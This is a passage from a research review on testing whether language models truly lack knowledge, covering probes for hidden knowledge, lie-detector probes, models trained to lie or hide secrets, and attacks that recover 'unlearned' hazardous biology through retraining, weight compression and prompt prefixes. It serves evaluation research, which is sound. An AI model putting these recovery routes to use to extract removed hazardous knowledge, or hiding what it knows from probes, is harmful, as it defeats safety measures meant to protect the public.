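The full study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these types because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and another model graded the answers. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer never appeared, the researchers added it to the candidates.

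The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score's (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

In every case, the best external score was the model's own judgement of proposed answers. Models could therefore often verify an answer that they were unlikely to generate. An evaluator can find this kind of knowledge with just a list of candidate answers and access to the probability of one reply, without using activations. Llama's gap was small because its judgements were nearly as good as the probe's rankings, although its answer probabilities were much worse.

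Most surprisingly, on 9% of questions a model never gave the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. The figure falls to 7.2% after excluding questions where the model gave a correct answer in other words or assigned the reference answer a probability of 1% or more. The Volvo question would be excluded because Gemma wrote "Volvo", though never "Volvo Buses".

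In these cases the researchers supplied the right answer, so the result shows recognition rather than recall. Across the three models, the top answer at temperature zero was right for 21.2% of questions. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The probe therefore still ranked a wrong answer first for about two-thirds of questions when a right answer was always on the list.

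The gap also depends on how low the external scores are, so a large gap doesn't mean that a model has stored a lot. With the reference answer on the list, the probe chose correctly for 34.5% of questions in Llama, which had the smallest gap, and 27.6% in Gemma, which had the largest.

### Could the probe have learned the answers itself?

A probe trained on enough labelled examples might learn the task from them instead of reading what the model has stored. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising each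 word's label. Their measure, *selectivity*, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to hold the information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity.

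Control tasks can also test whether a probe relies on other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. The property the probes were meant to predict was more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same point. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they had learned more than position.

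*Inside-Out* reports no control task, but it has other safeguards. The researchers kept the test questions out of the probe's 2,000 training questions. They also checked for marriages that appeared in both sets in reverse, such as a training question about who Ann's husband is and a test question about who his wife is. The probe is linear, and it did almost as well with half the training data. The probe is therefore unlikely to have learned the test facts directly.

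A probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers to different questions may only learn which questions are easy for the model. To prevent this, the researchers also trained theirs on one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and only on questions where the model's top answer was right. K compares answers within a single question, so a probe that only detected easy questions would not raise it.

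These precautions leave several shortcuts open:

- *Likely answers.* The right answers in the training data were always the model's top answers, and the wrong ones came from random sampling at a high temperature. The probe could have learned to favour answers the model finds likely. But this would have counted against answers the model never gave, so it can't explain the 9%.
- *Frequent names.* The researchers removed overlapping questions but describe no such check for answers, and one company can make many products. The probe could have learned that some companies are often the right answer. A control task with a random label for each company would show how easily it memorises names. This shortcut is less plausible for marriages, where few answers repeat, and the probe did better than the external scores there too.
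- *Form.* The right answers in training all matched the wording of a database, and the reference answers added in testing came from the same database. The probe may have learned what a typical entry looks like. Many wrong answers were also plain names, which limits how much this could help.

A classifier trained only on the question and the text of each answer would have tested the last two possibilities. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that the activations help rank answers, but the size of the gap is less certain.

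Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that such comparisons can change the conclusion. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, they had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which were correct. A simple classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, did at least as well as the probes. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot, so visible features would probably be less informative for the short names in *Inside-Out*.

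In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or another model's. For two of the three models tested on factual questions, the other model's activations worked about as well. Such a probe may detect that a question is easy for models in general.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any difference between them. On the remaining questions, a model's own activations had a consistent advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The factual result suggests that probes read something specific to the model, but that this explains only a small part of their success.

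### Hidden from which tests?

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as hidden only if *every* external score does worse than the probe. The study tested three such scores, with one wording per question, no worked examples and no reasoning before the answer. A better external test could shrink or remove the gap.

In their logic experiments, Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

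Most of this information was also in the model's output probabilities. The model always preferred "yes", but less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, and the strength of this preference distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. When the researchers counted only a strong preference for "yes" as a yes, accuracy rose to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's. In Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the AUC from the output probabilities.

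Moving a cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the order of the answers, and K depends only on that order. The tasks also differ, since the logic questions include the premises, while the factual questions rely on what the model has stored. But the experiments show that a model's replies can suggest it lacks knowledge that its activations contain, even when its output probabilities also reveal that knowledge.

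Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be a failure of recall that the right context would fix. The two explanations are compatible. Gekhman co-wrote both studies.

The later work by Gekhman and colleagues supports the recall explanation, because reasoning brought out answers that repeated sampling rarely reached. One of its two question sets covered the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. Reasoning helped weaker models most, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. But the two studies tested different models, so we don't know whether reasoning would bring out the answers that only the probe had found.

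Which explanation is right matters little to a claim that the model lacks the fact, because in both cases the model has stored something about it. The explanations differ in who could retrieve the fact. If only a probe can reach it, retrieving it requires the model's weights and a list of candidate answers, whereas an ordinary user might come across it if the right context is enough to bring it out.

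### Information can be present but unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe might recover the number of letters in "Canberra" from the activations, even if the model doesn't use that number to answer questions about Australia. To test for use, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change.

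*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) probes models for the answers to multiple-choice questions. The method adapts a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto took questions a model could answer, averaged the difference between its activations on the right option and on the wrong ones, and used this average as a direction. Dingeto then treated the option whose activations lay furthest along that direction as the one the model recognises.

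Dingeto then told eight models to give wrong answers. The probe still picked the right option for 70% to 87% of the questions the models knew. For questions they did not know, it picked the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the probe had been relying on clues in the options, it should have done about as well on both sets of questions.

Dingeto tested whether the model used the direction by adding it to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore influences the answer, but adding it usually did not make the model choose that option.

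Results for other directions are less encouraging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that separated true from false across many subjects, but pushing the activations along it slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers. Directions specific to one subject worked better. The model may not rely on the general direction, even though a probe can easily read it.

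Behaviour that depends on a fact is more direct evidence that the model uses it than a successful probe is. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of information while denying that they had it. They found that methods using only the models' text uncovered the information best in two of three settings, and methods using activations did best in the third.

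### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can miss information that another probe finds in the same activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model must tell an ally the secret number and tell a rival the other one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a probe to read the secret number from conversations with the ally.

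On conversations with the rival, this probe had an AUC of 0.006, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on conversations with both had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. An evaluator who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

In every ally conversation, the true number was also the answer the model was meant to give, so training on these conversations could not teach the first probe to tell the two apart. A probe that had learned to predict the required answer would fit the training data perfectly but be wrong every time the model had to lie. The first probe's near-zero AUC also shows that its scores contained information, since reversing them would make the probe almost perfect.

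The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much the better mixture helped. The game states the number in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input, which is easier than finding a fact the model learned in training. Neither limit affects the main point that a failed probe may have learned the wrong thing.

It is easy to train a probe on the wrong examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several published probes for lying and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. The largest training set has 129,776 responses, while the smallest has one pair, "yes" and "no" in reply to the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

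The evidence on whether probes work outside the subjects they were trained on is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they generally fail on new tasks, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such results. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and events in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but all were barely better than chance (AUC about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all these kinds of example together worked well on all of them, so the information was there and the narrower probes had learned directions that missed it.

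Unusual wording can make probes fail too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements without changing the facts being tested, for example by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French. The less a statement resembled ordinary training text, the worse probes separated true from false. This happened even when the researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the cause was not just a mismatch between the probes' training and test data. The model's answers when asked whether the statements were true were even more sensitive to the changes.

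Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. For claims that a model lacks some knowledge, it matters more that a typo in a statement can't remove a fact from the weights. If a probe succeeds on the original wording and fails on the altered one, the model still has the fact, but the fact is harder to detect in its activations.

A probe can also fail because it examines the wrong layer or token, or because no single direction captures how the model represents the fact. A failed probe is therefore evidence that the model lacks the fact only if the same probe passes a positive control with similar wording and a similar subject. Dingeto warns that a model trained specifically to hide what it recognises could defeat the method. The control does not rule this out, because a developer could train a model to hide one subject and leave the control facts readable.

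## Has unlearned knowledge gone, or only one way of reaching it?

Developers sometimes use *unlearning* to change a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous biology, but keeps its other abilities. This takes far less compute than training a new model without the unwanted texts.

Unlearning usually counts as successful if the model scores near chance on a multiple-choice test of the target subject and loses little accuracy on general tests such as MMLU. For hazardous biology, the target test is usually WMDP-Bio. A developer who concludes from a near-chance score that the knowledge is gone is relying on one test format.

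Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter definition. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. An unlearning method has removed this fact if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. In the notation of information theory:

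I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information the weights contain about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so evaluators use indirect tests. The main one is *relearning*, in which they train the unlearned model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns.

### How RMU disturbs a model's activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, is a common method that the team behind WMDP published in 2024. It trains the model on texts about the target subject and on other texts, and adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

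loss = |h(target text) − c·u|² + α·|h(other text) − h₀(other text)|²

Here h is the list of activations at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer, and c·u is a random list of numbers. The first term pushes the activations for the target subject towards c·u. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for everything else as they were.

When someone asks the model about the target subject, its later layers receive something close to noise, so its answer gets worse. But the loss has no term for any particular fact, and it does not require the model to erase what other layers store.

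Other methods change the model's predictions. *Gradient ascent* makes the target text less probable, and *negative preference optimization* (NPO) treats that text as an example of a bad answer.

### The reversals of 2024

In 2024, several groups found that a little further training could undo the effects of these methods. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Jakub Łucki and colleagues. RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples from outside the target subject raised it to 62.4%.

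Five unrelated examples can't teach a model hundreds of biology facts. They might have taught it to exploit clues in the answer options, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the much larger models that O'Brien and colleagues tested scored at most 55% when shown only the options.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, obtained similar reversals with harmless public text. In one test, they made Llama 2 unlearn the Harry Potter books and then asked it which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. It answered "Emily". After they retrained it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger".

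Hu and colleagues also tested whether any further training would restore performance. After gradient ascent, a model scored 24.7% on WMDP questions. Retraining on general text about related subjects raised this to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German, but retraining on gibberish left it at 25.1%. The related text might have taught the model some answers. For the Harry Potter test and two tests with invented material, they ruled this out by taking a model that had not gone through the earlier steps and training it on the same text, which brought no improvement. They do not report this check for WMDP.

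A smaller experiment suggests that relearning works better when the retraining text is closely connected to the unlearned fact. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test after the longest retraining. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. A failed relearning test is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone when the fact has little connection to the retraining text.

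Deeb and Roger designed their test to separate relearning from ordinary learning. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Their measure compares the result with the original model:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

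For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%. This held for three unlearning methods (RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers) at settings that reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%.

The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, that is about 80% of the original model's margin. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 38% by guessing.

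Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger made up birthdays for fictional people, took a model that had never seen them, and retrained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so it could infer little from the questions alone. The second was a positive control, using a model that was certain to contain the birthdays. Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of its layers to store the birthdays, then only the second half to hide them. Accuracy fell to 35% after the hiding and rose to 83% after retraining.

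In one exception, a model had learned the birthdays in a short extra phase of training, and two of the three unlearning methods left a recovery rate below 35%, which may be little more than guessing. Tests on newly taught facts can therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on older knowledge. Deeb and Roger also warn that failing to recover facts through retraining does not prove they were removed, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model.

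### What newer methods changed

The methods in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since tried to make unlearning more precise and harder to undo. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared RMU and three other older methods with two from 2026, PALU and AS. PALU makes the model uncertain about the first few tokens of an answer. AS reduces the model's attention to important words in the material it should forget.

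The researchers took harmless questions whose answers each model appeared to have forgotten and tried to recover those answers without retraining. One way was to sample the model's answers at random. Another was to compress the model by storing its weights less precisely, which can cancel the small changes that unlearning makes. The table shows the share of direct questions that the models then answered correctly.

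| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B, random sampling | Llama 3.1 8B, compression | Qwen3 14B, random sampling | Qwen3 14B, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 73.5% | 59.2% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 4.0% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| AS | 78.1% | 55.9% | 96.0% | 79.0% |

Few answers were recovered from Llama after PALU, but the method also halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks, so the low recovery rates may partly reflect general damage. In Qwen3 14B, PALU left about half of the answers recoverable. AS did worse than RMU in three of the four comparisons. Its high recovery rates under random sampling suggest that often the right answer was no longer the most likely one but still had a substantial probability.

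### One model, opposite verdicts

Retraining may bring knowledge back in only one format. Hu and colleagues tested four versions of Zephyr 7B, a small chat model, on WMDP questions. They measured multiple-choice accuracy. They also removed the options and had GPT-4 grade the written answers from 1 to 10.

| Version of the model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 5.92 |
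| After RMU | 0.31 | 1.89 |
| After RMU and retraining | 0.48 | 2.24 |
| After RMU, a reset of the damaged layer and retraining | 0.40 | 4.84 |

Ordinary retraining restored most of the multiple-choice accuracy but barely improved the written answers, so an evaluator who used only one of the tests could report either that the knowledge had returned or that it was still missing, depending on the test. Most of the written answers were just one token repeated. The retrained model could often rank the right option first but couldn't write a sentence about the subject, so its low written score is weak evidence of what it had stored.

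In the last version, clearing the weights that RMU had corrupted let the model write again, and its written score recovered most of what it had lost. But its multiple-choice accuracy was lower than after ordinary retraining, perhaps because clearing the weights also destroyed something useful.

Formatting also affects the score of an unlearned model that nobody has retrained. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, gave WMDP-Bio to a Zephyr 7B model after RMU unlearning. The model had scored 66.5% beforehand. Afterwards, only about 40% of its replies began with one of the four option letters. The rest were invalid replies, such as explanations or gibberish.

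The researchers' figures give three different scores for this model, depending on how its replies are counted. The score is 14% if invalid replies count as wrong, 30% with letter scoring, and 39% if only valid replies count. Because 14% is below what guessing would give, it makes the model look more ignorant than someone who has never studied biology, but much of the shortfall comes from failing to answer in the required form.

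When the model gave an invalid reply, the letter it rated most probable was correct only 25% of the time, the same as guessing, so the invalid replies did not appear to hide right answers. Jang and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations and found no meaningful information about the answers. They describe RMU's removal of knowledge as robust.

Their tests don't support a conclusion that strong. Deeb and Roger retrained what appears to be the same publicly released model and recovered most of its lost accuracy. RMU turns activations on the target subject into noise, so a probe can fail even if the facts remain in the model's weights.

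Probes revealed more about another method, ELM. After ELM, the model gave valid replies to more than 90% of the questions but scored only about 30%. When Jang and colleagues put filler text in another language, with no biology in it, before each question, the score rose to 57.3%, and probes that had found little on the plain questions now found the answers. The same change had almost no effect after RMU, so a prompt that exposes one method's weakness may miss another's.

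### Can the test put the knowledge back?

Feng and colleagues raise the opposite concern, information injection, which could lead an evaluator to report that unlearning had failed when it had succeeded.

Their main example is an automated search for a *prefix*, a string of text placed before every question. The search adjusts the string until the unlearned model does well on a handful of sample questions, and the evaluator then uses that string for the whole test. With one such prefix, an unlearned model reached 53.9% on WMDP-Bio, close to the original model's accuracy, when Feng and colleagues scored the option letters, but 26.3% in open-ended generation.

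The two percentages have different baselines. Guessing scores close to zero when the model has to write the answer, so a written score of 26.3% could reflect considerable knowledge. The prefix's very small effect on that score is more informative. (A caption in the paper describes this format as choosing the most probable answer text, in which case 26.3% would be close to guessing.) In either case, the prefix made the model better at choosing letters but not much better at giving the answers.

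Feng and colleagues then ask whether a prefix could contain the answers. Specifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The test has about 1,300 questions, and earlier researchers had reached about 55% with a prefix of 100 tokens:

information needed ≈ 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the prefix can specify log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits:

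information available ≈ 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits

On this estimate, the prefix has just enough room for all the correct answers. The amount needed is smaller, because a model that guesses gets some questions right. After the usual correction for guessing, a score of 55% implies that the model knows 40% of the answers, which would take about 1,040 bits.

But capacity is only an upper limit, and having room for 1,300 answers does not show that the prefix contains them. To use the full 1,500 bits, the prefix would have to be a perfect code, and the model would have to be able to look up each answer in it. The search also used fewer than ten sample questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits of information. Any information about the other answers would have had to come from the models used in the search.

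A prefix could raise the score with much less information. It might reverse some of the disturbance that unlearning caused, which would show that the knowledge was still there. Or it might lead the model to rely more on clues in the options, such as their length. This is a serious possibility, because the 53.9% score is no higher than the best score larger models achieved without seeing the questions. It would also explain why the prefix helped so little when the model had to produce the answer's text.

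To support their argument, Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment with Llama 3.2 1B. They trained one copy of the model on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorised the answers, then used that copy and seven of the questions to find a prefix. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary model, which had not been trained on the test, its accuracy on the full test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They interpret the rise as injected knowledge. The rise is about 177 additional correct answers, and the seven sample questions can account for at most seven of them. The rest would have had to pass from the memorising copy into the prefix even though the search used only those seven questions. It seems more likely that the prefix made a small model better at multiple choice or at exploiting clues. Searching for a prefix with the ordinary model could help to decide between these explanations. If that prefix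 raised the score just as much, the memorised answers would not be the cause.

The experiment still weakens the common inference that if a prefix raises an unlearned model's score, unlearning had only hidden the facts. The prefix raised the ordinary model's score by 14 points, even though that model had no unlearning to reverse.

Further training can mislead evaluators in the same way. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictitious authors from TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before these authors were invented, on up to 500 of the questions. It became significantly better at the questions it had not seen. It couldn't have remembered the answers, so it must have learned something from the training questions that helped with the others. The same kind of check found little improvement on Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays,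 so evaluators need to run it on every set of questions they use for relearning.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose the amount of information a test could inject, which they call an *injection budget*. They admit that their ways of measuring it are rough.

### From one score to a matrix

They also propose a *cross-format leakage matrix*, which reports how much supposedly forgotten knowledge a model reveals in each format. One of their experiments shows why testing a single format is not enough. For each WMDP-Bio question, they searched for a short added text that would make the model give the right answer. A search succeeded if it found such a text below a set length, and they applied three standards for what counts as giving the answer. The table compares the success rates of two unlearned models with that of the original.

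| What the model had to do | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the right letter to the other three letters | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Prefer the right letter to every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| Write the right answer | Lower | Higher |

In the first row, neither method appears to have done much, while in the second, both appear to have worked well. In the third, NPO appears to have made the knowledge easier to extract, but another measure suggests the opposite. Feng and colleagues also divided the length of each written answer by the length of the shortest text that produced it, so a lower ratio means the answer was harder to extract. The median ratio was 2.50 for the original model and 1.58 after NPO.

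Feng and colleagues usually needed fewer examples to retrain unlearned models when the retraining material had the same format as the unlearning data, whether multiple-choice questions or continuous text. After retraining, the models tended to recover their accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring, particularly after unlearning with NPO. An evaluator who reports that retraining failed should therefore also report the format of the retraining material.

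Comparing formats in a matrix does not solve the problem of injection, where the test itself supplies knowledge. A high score in one format could come from remaining knowledge, clues in the answer options, or other help from the test. Each format's column needs the original model's score as a positive control, and ideally the score of a model that never had the knowledge.

### Asking for the same fact indirectly

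A matrix can also include questions that test the same fact in different ways. Qian and colleagues wrote questions that combine an unlearned fact with another one. For example, they asked on which continent Louis Joseph, a French prince, held citizenship, instead of asking for his nationality. Other questions required the model to rule out alternatives or reason backwards from something false.

Forgetting here means the share of the original model's accuracy that was lost. One older method estimates how training on the target text would change the weights, then subtracts those changes. It removed 59.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on direct questions and 63.5% on two-step questions like the one about the continent, but only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards. AS removed 5.8% on direct questions, while accuracy on the backwards questions rose by 44% relative to the original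 model.

Indirect questions are not always a better test of whether a fact remains. A model that knows nothing about Louis Joseph could guess "Europe" from the name. Questions that rule out alternatives narrow the choice, as multiple choice does. Unlearning can also damage a model's reasoning, so the model might fail an indirect question about a fact it still has. For example, RMU removed 22.0% of Llama's accuracy on direct questions but 87.9% on questions about what several things have in common.

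Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether unlearning a claim through one set of questions also stops a model from correctly answering other questions about it. They extracted claims from published papers and wrote up to eight questions about each, including multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions. They split the questions into two sets covering the same claims, applied unlearning to one set, and then tested on both.

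With OLMo 3 7B and claims from computer science, one method lowered accuracy on the first set from 94.2% to 58.2% but hardly changed it on the second, from 89.2% to 88.2%. The model had apparently learned to avoid certain questions instead of losing the claims behind them. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because a model can work out some of the answers from general knowledge. For example, a model could guess without having read the paper that training a multilingual system only on English improves its English results but worsens its results in other languages.

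Some runs with Llama 3 8B did lower accuracy on both sets. Unlearning the first set of medical claims with a version of NPO cut accuracy from 71.9% to 26.7% on that set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the second. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so the method had damaged much more than the model's knowledge of the claims.

In another run, which used claims from retracted papers, accuracy on the set targeted for unlearning fell to 1.8%. A model that lacked these claims would score higher by guessing, since most of the questions have only a few possible answers. A score so far below chance suggests that the model had learned to avoid the correct answers or had stopped replying in the required form.

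### Comparison with a model that never learned the facts

Unlearning is meant to produce a model like one that never saw the material. Such a model might do much better than chance, so a score near chance may be the wrong target. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) tested this in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, using models that answer questions about images. They trained each model on 1,000 questions, 100 of which it would later have to forget. They also trained a reference copy on only the other 900.

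In the main experiments, the reference models answered 77% to 82% of the 100 questions correctly without having trained on them, because they could work out most of the answers from the image and general knowledge. An unlearned model that scored 25% on these questions would do much worse than a model that had never seen them.

Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models with six methods at three strengths. Accuracy on the material the models were meant to keep fell below 70% in 64 of them. Unlearning brought the scores of 78% of the other 170 closer to those of a reference model that had never learned the material to be removed, but it moved the activations of 94% further from the reference model's. A model can therefore come to answer more like one that never learned the material without becoming more like it internally.

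The researchers also tested whether forgotten answers returned when they changed the order of the options, using models trained with the options in varying orders. On a set of science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% of the forgotten questions correctly after the reordering, compared with 6% for the reference. The gap suggests that some of the forgetting applied only to the original order of the options.

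The 6% can't be a share of all 100 questions, because this reference model answered 82 of them correctly in the original order. It is probably a share of the 18 that the model got wrong, in which case 6% is a single question. The comparison is the right one, but a result this small needs repeating with many more questions.

Khan and colleagues found that ordinary mistakes could also spoil such comparisons. One of their benchmarks had 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. A random split would have left copies of about half of the questions to be forgotten in the material the model was meant to keep. In another check, they left the options out of the prompt and accepted any reply that contained the right letter. A model scored 87% by this rule, and 84% when they deliberately used a wrong letter as the answer key.

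The reference models were practical to train because Khan and colleagues had added the questions in a short phase of extra training, which they could repeat without the 100 questions. For facts that a model learned during its main training, a comparable reference requires training a new model from scratch on data without those facts.

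## Can leaving facts out of the training data make a model ignorant, and how can that be shown?

A developer can also try to keep facts out of a model by removing the texts that contain them before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the biology that WMDP-Bio covers. They also trained an identical model on the unfiltered data, which gave them a comparison that studies of unlearning usually lack. Few claims that a model lacks some knowledge have been tested in as many ways, but the conclusion still depends on the test format.

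### What the filter removed

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. For the *strong filter* model, the researchers removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase with more scientific text. For the *weak filter* model, they did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and rejected only about half of them.

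On a labelled sample, the list of terms caught 98% of documents with the unwanted biology, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filtered models' training data therefore lacked some ordinary biology too. Their general scores stayed close to the unfiltered model's. On MMLU, the model trained with the strong filter scored 43.2% and the one trained with the weak filter scored 44.8%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

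The design favoured the filter in one respect, because the researchers took the filter's terms from a collection of papers that includes those the WMDP-Bio questions are based on. The filter may therefore remove the answers to those questions more thoroughly than it removes the rest of the subject.

### Chance in one format, above chance in another

The table gives the models' accuracy on WMDP-Bio, including the 405 questions that other models could guess from the options alone and the 868 robust ones. Random guessing would score 25% in every column.

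| Model | All questions | Guessable | Robust | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Differences of less than a point mean little here, because the paper reports slightly different scores for the same models in different places.

Both filtered models look completely ignorant under text scoring, but in multiple choice they still score nine or ten points above chance on the robust questions. By that measure, the filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance.

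Text scoring is the less sensitive format, since even the unfiltered model scored only 36%, but that explains only part of the difference. If text scoring shrank every model's lead over chance in the same proportion, a model with half the unfiltered model's lead would score about 31%. The strong filter model scored 24.4%, and on 1,076 questions a gap that size is very unlikely to be luck. Whatever raises the filtered models' scores in multiple choice mostly stops helping when the options are hidden.

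Clues in the options would produce this pattern. Larger models scored up to 34% on the robust set when shown only the options, so the filtered models could have got most of their scores without biology knowledge. General biology could also help a model reject a wrong option. Still, the filtered models may recognise a few answers that text scoring does not detect.

### A suppressed model can look more ignorant

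O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that its activations for texts on the target subject no longer resemble the original ones. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which then scored slightly lower than the filtered models in multiple choice and slightly higher by text scoring. An evaluator who used only multiple choice would therefore have judged this model more ignorant than the filtered ones, although it had trained on all of the biology texts.

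The likely reason is that the two models fail differently. The question and four options in a multiple-choice prompt are full of words that trigger the disturbance, so the suppressed model can't compare the options or use clues in them. A filtered model processes the same prompt normally and can still use the clues. Text scoring removes most of that advantage. The suppressed model also still stores many of the facts, which can affect the probabilities it gives to the answers.

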